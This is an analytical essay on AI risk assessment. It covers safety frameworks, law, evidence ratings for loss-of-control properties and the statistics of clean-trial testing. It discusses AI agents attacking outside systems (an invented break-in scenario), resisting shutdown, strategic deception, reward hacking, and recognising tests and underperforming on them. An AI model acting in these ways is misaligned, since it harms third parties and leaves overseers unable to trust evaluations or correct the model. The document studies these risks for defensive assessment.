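OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for deciding which risks to track, based partly on Meta's earlier framework. The main difference is that OpenAI separates plausibility from measurability. A risk is plausible if staff can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and measurable if they have tests that closely track the potential for that harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a risk meets all five criteria, OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category and tests models for it before release. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk that fails a criterion can become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without the same commitments.

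The measurability criterion can exclude risks such as nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The move was not based on a finding that the weapons were less dangerous. A model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help is also a Research Category, because the threat model is immature. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, arguing that its risks don't fit the criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions.

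Five months later, Google DeepMind judged a similar harm differently, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it tests for in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Its staff start with the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capability a model would need to follow one. This doesn't require a simulation, but it leaves out any path that the staff don't foresee or that they consider minor.

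*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that most developers' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare test results with them. Under Anthropic's policy, which also worked this way before the company rewrote it in February 2026, staff who wanted to show that a model was below a threshold had to argue that they had mapped the likeliest and most consequential threat models and had not skipped any that carried substantial risk. To meet the first requirement, staff needed a rough idea of how likely the threat models were before studying them. The second was hard to meet because someone had to look at a threat model to know that it carried little risk.

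OpenAI uses a much lower bar at a later stage. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. A model has such capabilities if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. "Cannot rule out" requires only that the capabilities be possible. Such a low bar is practical here because cyberattacks are one of only three categories that have already passed the screening.

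The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The Research Categories partly address this, but only for risks that somebody has named. Other developers' frameworks have the same gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice, and Meta has since published a new version of its framework.

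### What the law requires

Lawmakers tend to rely on foreseeability. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. They must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Foreseeability is close to plausibility, because a provider can judge whether a sensible person would have anticipated the misuse without estimating its probability. Probability matters at the next step, since the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

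Few organisations are well placed to apply this test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. A provider that never makes such a list can easily mistake a scenario it failed to foresee for one that nobody could have foreseen.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the EU Code of Practice. Signatories must assess four named risks, however plausible or probable they consider them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, write scenarios for each risk they identify, and estimate its probability and severity, in words if they prefer. They still choose which scenarios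 to write about the four named risks.

The Code can therefore cover a risk that a developer's own framework leaves out. For OpenAI, persuasion is one such risk, to the extent that it amounts to harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, but in May it published a separate framework relating its practices to the Code and to California law.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. "Foreseeable" again depends on plausibility, but "material" is less clear. In securities law, American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against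 its magnitude. If they read SB 53 the same way, a severe enough scenario could qualify even at a low probability. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to a million dollars for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. These fines also give developers a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

Reports of new incidents change which failures are foreseeable. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about tests at several companies in which models had "gained internet access" without specific instructions to do so. After that, a developer could hardly call the break-in scenario unforeseeable. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that an attack by the company's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

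### The break-in under two tests

The invented break-in easily meets Meta's plausibility criterion, because the causal pathway is clear and staff can simulate it with a decoy server. It arguably also meets the fourth criterion, since nobody can take back a copied database. But a $100,000 loss isn't catastrophic, and the outcome isn't net new, because people were guessing administrators' passwords long before AI agents existed. The scenario therefore falls outside the framework, and Meta's other safety processes would have to deal with it.

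The scenario also fails to qualify under SB 53 because the damage is one ten-thousandth of the law's threshold, although the risk is foreseeable and the law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Both tests are for catastrophes, so neither result means that the break-in is unlikely. It's reasonable to handle smaller harms elsewhere, but a small failure can share most of its causes with a large one. If the server had belonged to a hospital group, every step up to the break-in could have been the same. An assessor who screens each scenario by the harm it ends in may therefore discard the best evidence about a much worse one. It would be safer to screen the whole category, "agent attacks an outside system", by its worst plausible outcome.

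### Rating the evidence for loss of control

Uuk and colleagues make the most detailed attempt so far to judge from experimental evidence how plausible a severe AI failure is. They study loss of control, which they define as developers losing the ability to reliably predict or steer a system. They focus on systems that would resist correction because keeping power helps them achieve their goals.

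From published threat models, they took eight properties that could contribute to such a failure. They then chose 19 studies that had tested AI models for one or more of these properties. Because some studies covered several, there were 25 pairs of a study and a property to rate. Three of the authors rated each pair on three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether the test measures the property at all. A model that recognises a test question, for example, may only have memorised it.
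- **Content validity** is whether the test covers all the important parts of the property.
- **External validity** is whether the result would hold in real use.

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided.

A fixed rule turns the three ratings into a label. If any rating is "insufficient", the study's evidence is "speculative". If none is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the evidence makes the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the result counts for or against it. Otherwise, the label is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

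Each property then gets an overall label based on all the studies of it. The label is "highly" only if at least one study earned that label and none points the other way, even weakly. It is "weakly" if the evidence mostly points one way, and "speculative" if the evidence is evenly split or all speculative. The last two columns show how the labels might change with stricter or more generous raters.

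| Property | Evidence for | Evidence against | Label | Stricter | More generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 2 weak, 1 speculative | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 1 weak | 1 weak | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only matched the intended one in training) | 1 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
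| Persuasion | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is under test) | 2 weak, 1 speculative | 1 high, 2 weak | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
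| Strategic deception | 4 weak, 2 speculative | 1 weak | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Six of the eight properties are rated "weakly plausible", and so is loss of control as a whole. The overall rating is a summary of the table, not a calculation, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

Uuk and colleagues insist that a label such as "weakly plausible" is not a probability. Most of the experimental literature doesn't discuss probabilities, and they thought they could defend a judgement about the quality of a study more easily than a number. They drop the likelihood from Glette-Iversen and colleagues' definition of plausibility and keep the strength of knowledge, along with the direction in which the evidence points. "Weakly plausible" therefore means that there is evidence for the danger, but with serious limitations. Many readers will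 take it to mean "rather unlikely", so anyone who quotes the verdict should quote the definition too.

The labels describe systems available up to mid-2025, and the paper warns that more capable models may behave differently. The riskiest label to apply to a newer model is "weakly implausible" for situational awareness, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

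The authors think that responsible testing may never achieve good external validity for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication, for example, would let a model try to spread across the real internet. None of the 25 pairs earned a "reasonable" rating for external validity, but a pair can still be labeled "highly plausible" under the authors' rule, since two "reasonable" ratings are enough. Six pairs had one for construct validity and missed the second because the test covered too little of the property. Researchers can often broaden a test without making it more dangerous, so some of the labels could change sooner than the authors' warning about external validity suggests.

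The ratings are fairly rough. All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on another 29. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to the paper, kappa is misleadingly low when most ratings fall in one category, and 79% of these were "proceed with caution". A measure designed for such cases gave 0.67. That defence is fair, but the scale doesn't distinguish much between studies when most ratings are the middle one. The raters also had access to some of the same AI-generated notes, which may have brought their scores closer together.

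### When "plausibility" means likelihood

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) use "plausible" very differently in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, which looks for promising policies against harms from AI in the news media, such as political manipulation. A language model rewrites short stories set in 2029 as if a set of policies had become law, then scores each story for severity, the number of people affected and plausibility. The instructions define plausibility as likelihood by the date of the story, on a scale from 1.0 (implausible) to 5.0 ("near-certain"). If a story scores below 3 for plausibility, the researchers drop that set of policies from the evaluation.

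The cut-off made little difference in this study because it applied less than 0.1% of the time. Low scores are unlikely because the instructions set 3.0 as the score for cases the model can't judge and 4.0 as the score for most solid cases. But the same scale could do harm if it were used for severe AI failures, because a scenario with a 1% chance of happening by 2029 would belong near the bottom and fail the cut-off, however many people it might kill. A rating of "low plausibility" on this scale removes a scenario, whereas the similar-sounding "weakly plausible" on Uuk and colleagues' scale is a reason to look for more evidence.

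It is also hard to justify treating a plausibility score of 2.9 differently from a 3.0. When six or seven people rated each of 234 earlier stories, they hardly agreed at all, with an average reliability score of only 0.07. The researchers then had 109 people rate 18 stories, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human averages. The model can therefore roughly reproduce an average opinion, but not precisely enough to support a distinction that small.

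### Screening in for cheap study

The objection to a low bar is that it lets too many scenarios into the assessment. People are good at inventing causal pathways, so if a pathway is all a scenario needs, most of the developer's 120 scenarios will pass. The staff will again have to divide their attention between the serious scenarios and dozens of trivial ones. Uuk and colleagues share some of this concern and warn regulators against diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence.

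But a scenario that passes doesn't have to get the full ten days. Suppose the staff spend half a day on each of the 120 scenarios and find that 12 deserve a full study. The initial reviews take 60 days and the full studies take 120, for a total of 180 days instead of 1,200. Similarly, when evidence of a catastrophic risk is weak, Uuk and colleagues recommend incident reporting and independent assessments, which could strengthen or weaken the case, rather than dismissing the risk.

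Developers already test capabilities in stages. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers, and adds expert testing or laboratory studies when it needs more evidence. Meta begins its hacking tests with simple challenges, such as breaking into one poorly defended machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk "moderate or lower" and stops there. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and delays deployment until it has run harder tests on realistic networks.

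This first stage is more sensitive than the 75% suggests. If a model has a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75.$$

A model that fails almost nine times out of ten can therefore still trigger the harder tests, as an assessor would want from a low-effort check.

The quick check also has to suit the scenario. Meta's simple challenges can show that an agent can break into a machine, but not that a contractor has left a gateway open or that the agent will attack a machine it should leave alone. For the break-in scenario, the assessor would do better to spend the half day scanning the gateways and running the agent against a decoy. If every gateway is closed, the assessor can set the scenario aside for this network and record why, so that someone knows to check again when the contractor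 builds the next one.

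## Estimating the probability of a scenario

Screening leaves the assessor with scenarios that deserve study but have no probability estimates. Few people know even roughly how often an AI agent will break into a stranger's system and do serious harm, but an engineer may know how often contractors leave gateways open, and a tester can find out how an agent behaves near a decoy. Risk analysts therefore split a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results.

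Every estimate after the first has to be conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened. For the break-in,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{attack} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success}).$$

Here are some invented numbers for one campaign, meaning a series of tests on one practice network.

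| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| The agent has internet access that nobody has noticed | 0.02 |
| It attacks an outside system | 0.1 |
| The attack succeeds | 0.3 |
| Serious harm follows before anyone intervenes | 0.2 |

The product is 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300. A developer that runs 40 independent campaigns a year has about a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. If all the contractor's customers run 1,000 campaigns between them, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is

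$$1 - (1 - 0.00012)^{1000} \approx 0.11.$$

Modest errors in the inputs change this 11% greatly. If all four inputs should be twice as high, the product is 16 times larger and the annual chance is about 85%. If all four should be half as high, it is about 0.7%. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of two when nobody has tested the agent. The errors may partly cancel. If each input were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, all four would be wrong in the same direction only one time in eight. But an assessor who is too optimistic about one step is often too optimistic about the rest, which makes the errors less likely to cancel.

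### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards through its causes. Analysts join the causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them are required. Unnoticed internet access, for example, could come from an open gateway (0.01, from the contractor's records) or from a connection that someone switched on for a software update and forgot to switch off (0.01, a guess). If the two are independent, the OR gate gives 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, which rounds to the 0.02 in the table. An attack might succeed only if the password is guessable (0.5) and the server doesn't require a second proof of identity (0.6, given a guessable password). The AND gate then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

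An event tree runs forwards through the campaign, splitting at each step depending on whether the step happens, so the analyst gets a probability for every way the campaign could end.

| How the campaign ends | Probability | Average number in 1,000 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| No unnoticed internet access | 0.98 | 980 |
| Access, but no attack on an outside system | 0.018 | 18 |
| An attack that fails | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
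| A break-in that someone stops in time | 0.00048 | 0.48 |
| Serious harm | 0.00012 | 0.12 |

The middle rows let the assessor check the inputs before anyone suffers serious harm. Together, the last three rows imply about two attacks a year on outside systems. If the customers' logs show ten in a year, at least one of the first two inputs is almost certainly too low.

Engineers first used both kinds of tree on a large scale in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

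A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. The analyst can connect one cause to many effects, enter new evidence at any node, and use Bayes' theorem to update the others. The drawback is that the tables can get large. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

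### Steps that depend on one another

A common mistake is to estimate each step on its own, as an average over all cases, and then multiply the averages. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody knows which. A strong agent succeeds in 50% of its attacks, and 35% of those successes lead to serious harm. For a weak agent, the figures are 10% and 5%. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, as in the first table, and their product is 0.06. But the true chance that an attack both succeeds and causes serious harm is

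$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 0.35) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 0.05) = 0.09.$$

The true figure is 50% higher because most successful attacks come from strong agents, which also do more harm. The correct fourth input would be 0.3 instead of 0.2.

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to be common, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Most current risk models assume the inputs are independent anyway. Modelling the links properly takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. Each link also needs its own estimate, which may be no better than a guess. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a reason to keep models small.

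### Campaigns that share a fault

The 11% estimate also depends on the assumption that the campaigns are independent, which is reasonable if the contractor builds a new network for each. Suppose instead that it builds one network this year and sends every customer a copy. If the original has an open gateway, so do all 1,000 copies, but a forgotten update connection is still a separate mistake by each customer. The table compares this arrangement with full independence and with the extreme case in which every way out comes from the original.

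| Source of the internet access | Chance of any serious harm in a year | Chance of three or more | Average number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes in each campaign | 11% | 0.03% | 0.12 |
| Half from the copied network, half from separate mistakes | 7% | 0.9% | 0.12 |
| All from the copied network | 2% | 1.9% | 0.12 |

The average stays the same, but sharing a fault concentrates the harm in a few very bad years. If every campaign has internet access, the other three steps produce an average of six serious harms, though the real number would probably be lower if the first victim's complaint reached the other customers in time for them to stop. The chance of three or more serious harms is about 70 times higher in the last row than in the first, so an insurer worried about paying several large claims at once would conclude that copying the network makes testing less safe. An assessor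 who looked only at the first column of figures would conclude that it makes testing safer.

The agent can also be a shared fault. A 0.1 chance of attack could mean that the agent attacks in one campaign out of ten, or that there is a 10% chance that the agent is one that attacks at every opportunity. If every customer tests the same agent on the same copied network, the second reading gives a 0.2% chance of a year with about 60 serious harms. Assessors should therefore state which reading they mean.

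When a contractor copies one network for several customers, a problem found in one copy also makes the same problem more likely in the others. Suppose a customer finds that its agent had internet access but can't tell why. If the contractor built each network separately, the chance that the next customer has the same problem is still 2%. If half the risk comes from the copied network, that chance rises to about 51%, and everyone should stop testing until someone has checked the original. An analyst can represent this in a Bayesian network with one node for the original and an arrow to each copy.

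### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Engineers call this whole procedure probabilistic risk assessment. It gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why it doesn't transfer easily to AI. Analysts of a power grid can combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

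The paper's solution is to keep the chain of steps but give the results in wide bands. Likelihood has nine levels. Level 8 runs from certainty down to 1 in 10, and each of the next seven levels covers a range ten times less likely than the one above it. Level 5, for example, runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which the paper compares to the chance that a natural pregnancy results in triplets. Level 0 is for events rarer than 1 in a trillion, and no level covers the range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Severity has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other harms such as economic damage.

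Assessors trace each scenario forwards from something the system can do, or backwards from a harm. They then estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. A simple misuse scenario might have three steps: the capability exists, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. Evidence that the system lacks a necessary capability can justify a lower probability. Assessors also have to consider how many opportunities for each step will arise during the period they are assessing, such as one year.

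That period makes a large difference to the hacking test. At 0.00012 per campaign, serious harm is at likelihood level 5, but at 11% a year it is at level 8. If the harm is a single death, perhaps because the outside system belongs to a hospital, the framework's risk table gives a score of 2 out of 9 for level 5 and 4 for level 8. An assessor who used the figure for one campaign in an annual assessment would therefore halve the score. Converting the estimates to levels removes only some of the uncertainty from the inputs. The annual estimates of 11% and 85% are both at level 8, but 0.7% is at level 6.

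The risk table can also rank a very unlikely catastrophe above a likelier but less severe harm. A harm that kills at least 500 million people scores 6 even at likelihood level 1, which means a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. A harm at the second severity level scores only 5 at the highest likelihood level.

Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record much more than the two levels. For each scenario, they write down:

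- the steps, and the likelihood and severity levels they assigned to them
- the main assumptions and the reasons for making them
- the quality and relevance of the evidence, with any known uncertainties or biases
- how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong

They also describe the system, its version, how much access they had to it and the period they are assessing. The paper's sample entries under system assumptions include "system has no direct internet access", which the testers in the hacking scenario also assumed about their network. If they had written this down, a reviewer could have asked who had checked it, although writing it down would not in itself have closed the gateway.

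If a team does the assessment, its members make their estimates separately and then compare their reasons. They don't have to agree, and the report uses the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. The framework also gives a group of related scenarios the score of the worst one. Using the maximum prevents averaging from hiding a serious scenario, but it can understate the chance that at least one scenario in a group happens. For example, ten independent scenarios with a 5% chance each are all at level 7, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 40%, which is level 8.

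### Two approaches to cyber misuse

The workshop paper compares two leading proposals for modelling AI risks quantitatively. Leading contributors to both helped write it, so it is not an independent review. In the scenario-based approach, analysts choose representative scenarios and estimate the expected harm from each. In the other, they use a Bayesian network to judge whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which a developer or regulator should act.

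Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the scenario-based approach to nine kinds of cyberattack by people using AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four factors:

$$\text{annual loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

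The probability of success is estimated through a chain of steps, like the one for the hacking test. Every step is necessary, so experts estimate the probability of each one assuming the attacker has completed the step before it. Their estimates also depend on the AI model's score on one of two sets of hacking tasks. Using the score captures some of the connection between steps, because a higher score can raise several of the probabilities together.

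The team first estimated losses without AI, then with the best AI of October 2025, and finally with a hypothetical AI that could do all the tasks. Nine human experts made the AI estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Language models playing the part of experts made them for all nine scenarios. Each expert gave a range for every factor. A computer then repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. This produced a distribution of possible annual losses for each scenario.

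With the AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario. With the hypothetical AI, expected losses were again significantly higher, and the spread was almost always wider. In the small-firm scenario, the human experts in some cases expected an increase more than ten times larger than the simulated experts did.

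Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often left out rare, very large losses by giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they started from. If nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. Leaving out the tenth lowers the average to $1 million, even if the estimator thinks a typical attack costs as much as before. Some of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

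The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and the AI systems behind them are now more than a year old. It hopes that publishing specific numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree, which is a good argument for the method even if the totals are wrong. An expert who estimated the annual loss directly could allow for things the formula leaves out, such as attackers making more attempts once attacks become more profitable. But if two experts' direct estimates were very different, nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the AI, the attackers or the damage.

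*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the second approach, with AI-assisted phishing as its case study. It argues that thresholds should be measurable probabilities that can trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or an audit. Its Bayesian network includes defences as well as attackers' capabilities, and analysts can update it with evidence from tests and incidents. However, a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show defenders reacting to attackers who then change their tactics.

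The approaches differ more in purpose than in mathematics, since Murray and colleagues also draw each scenario as a Bayesian network. A model that covers only selected scenarios leaves out the harm from all the others, so its total is closer to a minimum. The workshop paper warns that this is a poor basis for a safety threshold, which needs a worst case or an upper limit. A minimum can still help a developer choose between precautions. In the hacking test, a scan that finds nine out of ten unnoticed connections would cut the risk per campaign to a tenth of its previous level, even if the estimates for the other three steps are badly wrong.

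### What other industries refuse to leave to chance

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates of the wider range of risks with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. A deterministic guarantee requires the system to be safe in a specified situation, however unlikely that situation is.

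Such guarantees are desirable partly because nobody can confirm very small probabilities by waiting for accidents. Some aviation requirements, for example, limit the probability of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a single aircraft would fly for more than 100,000 years, on average, before its first such failure, so engineers have to get most of their confidence from the design.

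Guarantees are harder to give for AI because developers train a model instead of specifying its behaviour part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can prove. In the meantime, a developer can more easily guarantee something about the agent's surroundings than about the agent. For example, the developer could run hacking tests on machines with no physical connection to any outside network. If an inspector confirmed that the machines were isolated, nobody would need to estimate how often an agent with internet access attacks a third party. The guarantee would still depend on the quality of the inspection, because the inspector could miss a cable.

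### When to give no number

Workshop participants doubted that a step with little evidence behind it is worth splitting into smaller steps, because the extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. They preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence and aim for at least the right order of magnitude, though sometimes even that isn't achievable.

A reasonable rule is to stop at a plausibility judgement when at least one step is only a guess and the values that can't be ruled out for that step would lead to different decisions. If every step has some evidence behind it, the assessor can give a probability range. If one step is a guess but its value wouldn't change the decision, an upper limit is enough.

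Suppose the contractor's customers have a new agent, and nobody has tested whether it attacks outside systems. The assessor has good evidence for the other three inputs and keeps them at 0.02, 0.3 and 0.2. Over 1,000 independent campaigns, the annual chance of serious harm is zero if the agent never attacks and about 70% if it always attacks when it can. The customers have agreed to accept no more than 1% a year, so whether they should go ahead depends on the missing input.

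Writing "11%" because 0.1 seemed a sensible guess would hide this. The assessor can instead work backwards from the 1% limit. The customers would exceed it if the agent attacked more than about once in every 120 campaigns in which it had internet access. The entry could then read: "Plausible. No probability given, because nobody has tested whether this agent attacks outside systems. Not acceptable if it does so more than once in 120 opportunities." The testers then know to measure how often the agent attacks their decoy server.

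## Checking whether an estimate is more precise than its evidence

The testers put a decoy server on a sealed network, run the new agent near it 50 times and see no attacks. This is only weak evidence against an attack rate of 2%, because an agent with that rate would get through 50 tests without attacking 36% of the time. An estimate of zero, or of a small figure such as 0.1%, would therefore be more precise than the tests can support.

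### What a run of clean tests proves

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, its chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

They call the approximation the rule of three.

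| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 358 | 0.83% | 8,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The contractor's customers could accept an attack in no more than one in 120 opportunities, so their testers need 358 trials without an attack. After 50 such trials, the annual chance of serious harm could be nearly 7%, which is above the 1% limit.

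The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so an assessor who enters 0.3% as *the* failure rate after 1,000 clean trials is claiming more than the tests showed. The number of clean trials needed to support a bound also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with agents trained by trial and error, needs about 45 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, and would need 59 at 95% confidence.

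Testers should also fix the number of trials beforehand. Suppose they plan 358 trials, see one attack and continue to 568, the number needed for a plan that allows one attack. Either plan alone has a 5% chance of passing an agent that attacks once in 120 opportunities. Switching from the first plan to the second after seeing an attack raises that chance to about 7.6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight published sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. One popular set, AdvBench, has 520. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, but for a model that does so for one prompt in 100, the chance is only 0.5%. Kaur rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless, because they are good evidence about common failures, even though they are very poor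 evidence about rare ones.

### When the bound does not hold

The formula assumes that graders detect every failure. If they detect only half, the bound doubles. Testers who use a language model as the grader therefore need to know how often it misses a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. Test authors often write a few dozen templates and reword each one many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. For 1,000 prompts made from 40 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the prompts provide about as much evidence as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation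 makes the system look safer than the evidence supports. Similarly, a hundred attempts by an expert to trick a model count as one trial if the expert bases each attempt on the result of the last.

Published results often leave out the information needed to make this correction. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

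The tests also have to represent real use. If they don't, finding no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the model could fail every time on a kind of request that nobody tested. Kaur found that prompts in two common benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Since those queries mostly reflect ordinary use, the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

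The most troublesome assumption for AI is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike a valve, some models can detect a test and deliberately underperform on it. If an agent recognises 90% of tests and never attacks during those, only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials are informative, and the results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. If it recognises every test, even three million clean trials provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

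The decoy test can also overestimate how often the agent would attack a real server in ordinary work, because the agent may be reckless only in exercises. In the break-in scenario, it attacks a real firm after the testers have told it that nothing is connected to the internet. The decoy test may still be a good guide to future hacking tests, since those are exercises too.

Kaur recommends checking the test with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The testers could train a copy of the agent to attack lookalike servers and see how often their procedure catches it. Suppose the procedure catches nine faulty agents in ten but also flags one acceptable agent in ten. One clean result would then cut the odds that the agent is faulty by a factor of nine, far more than one more prompt from a fixed list could. However, if the real agent recognises the test and the faulty copy doesn't,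 the procedure will look better than it is.

### What aircraft software engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem when computers took over flight controls. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

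Testers also fix the faults they find, but the benefit shrinks as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test data from a military-style command and control program. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times the estimate. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

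A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long clean run to be confident in the repaired program. The same applies when a developer retrains an agent that failed a test, because the earlier clean trials were of a different model.

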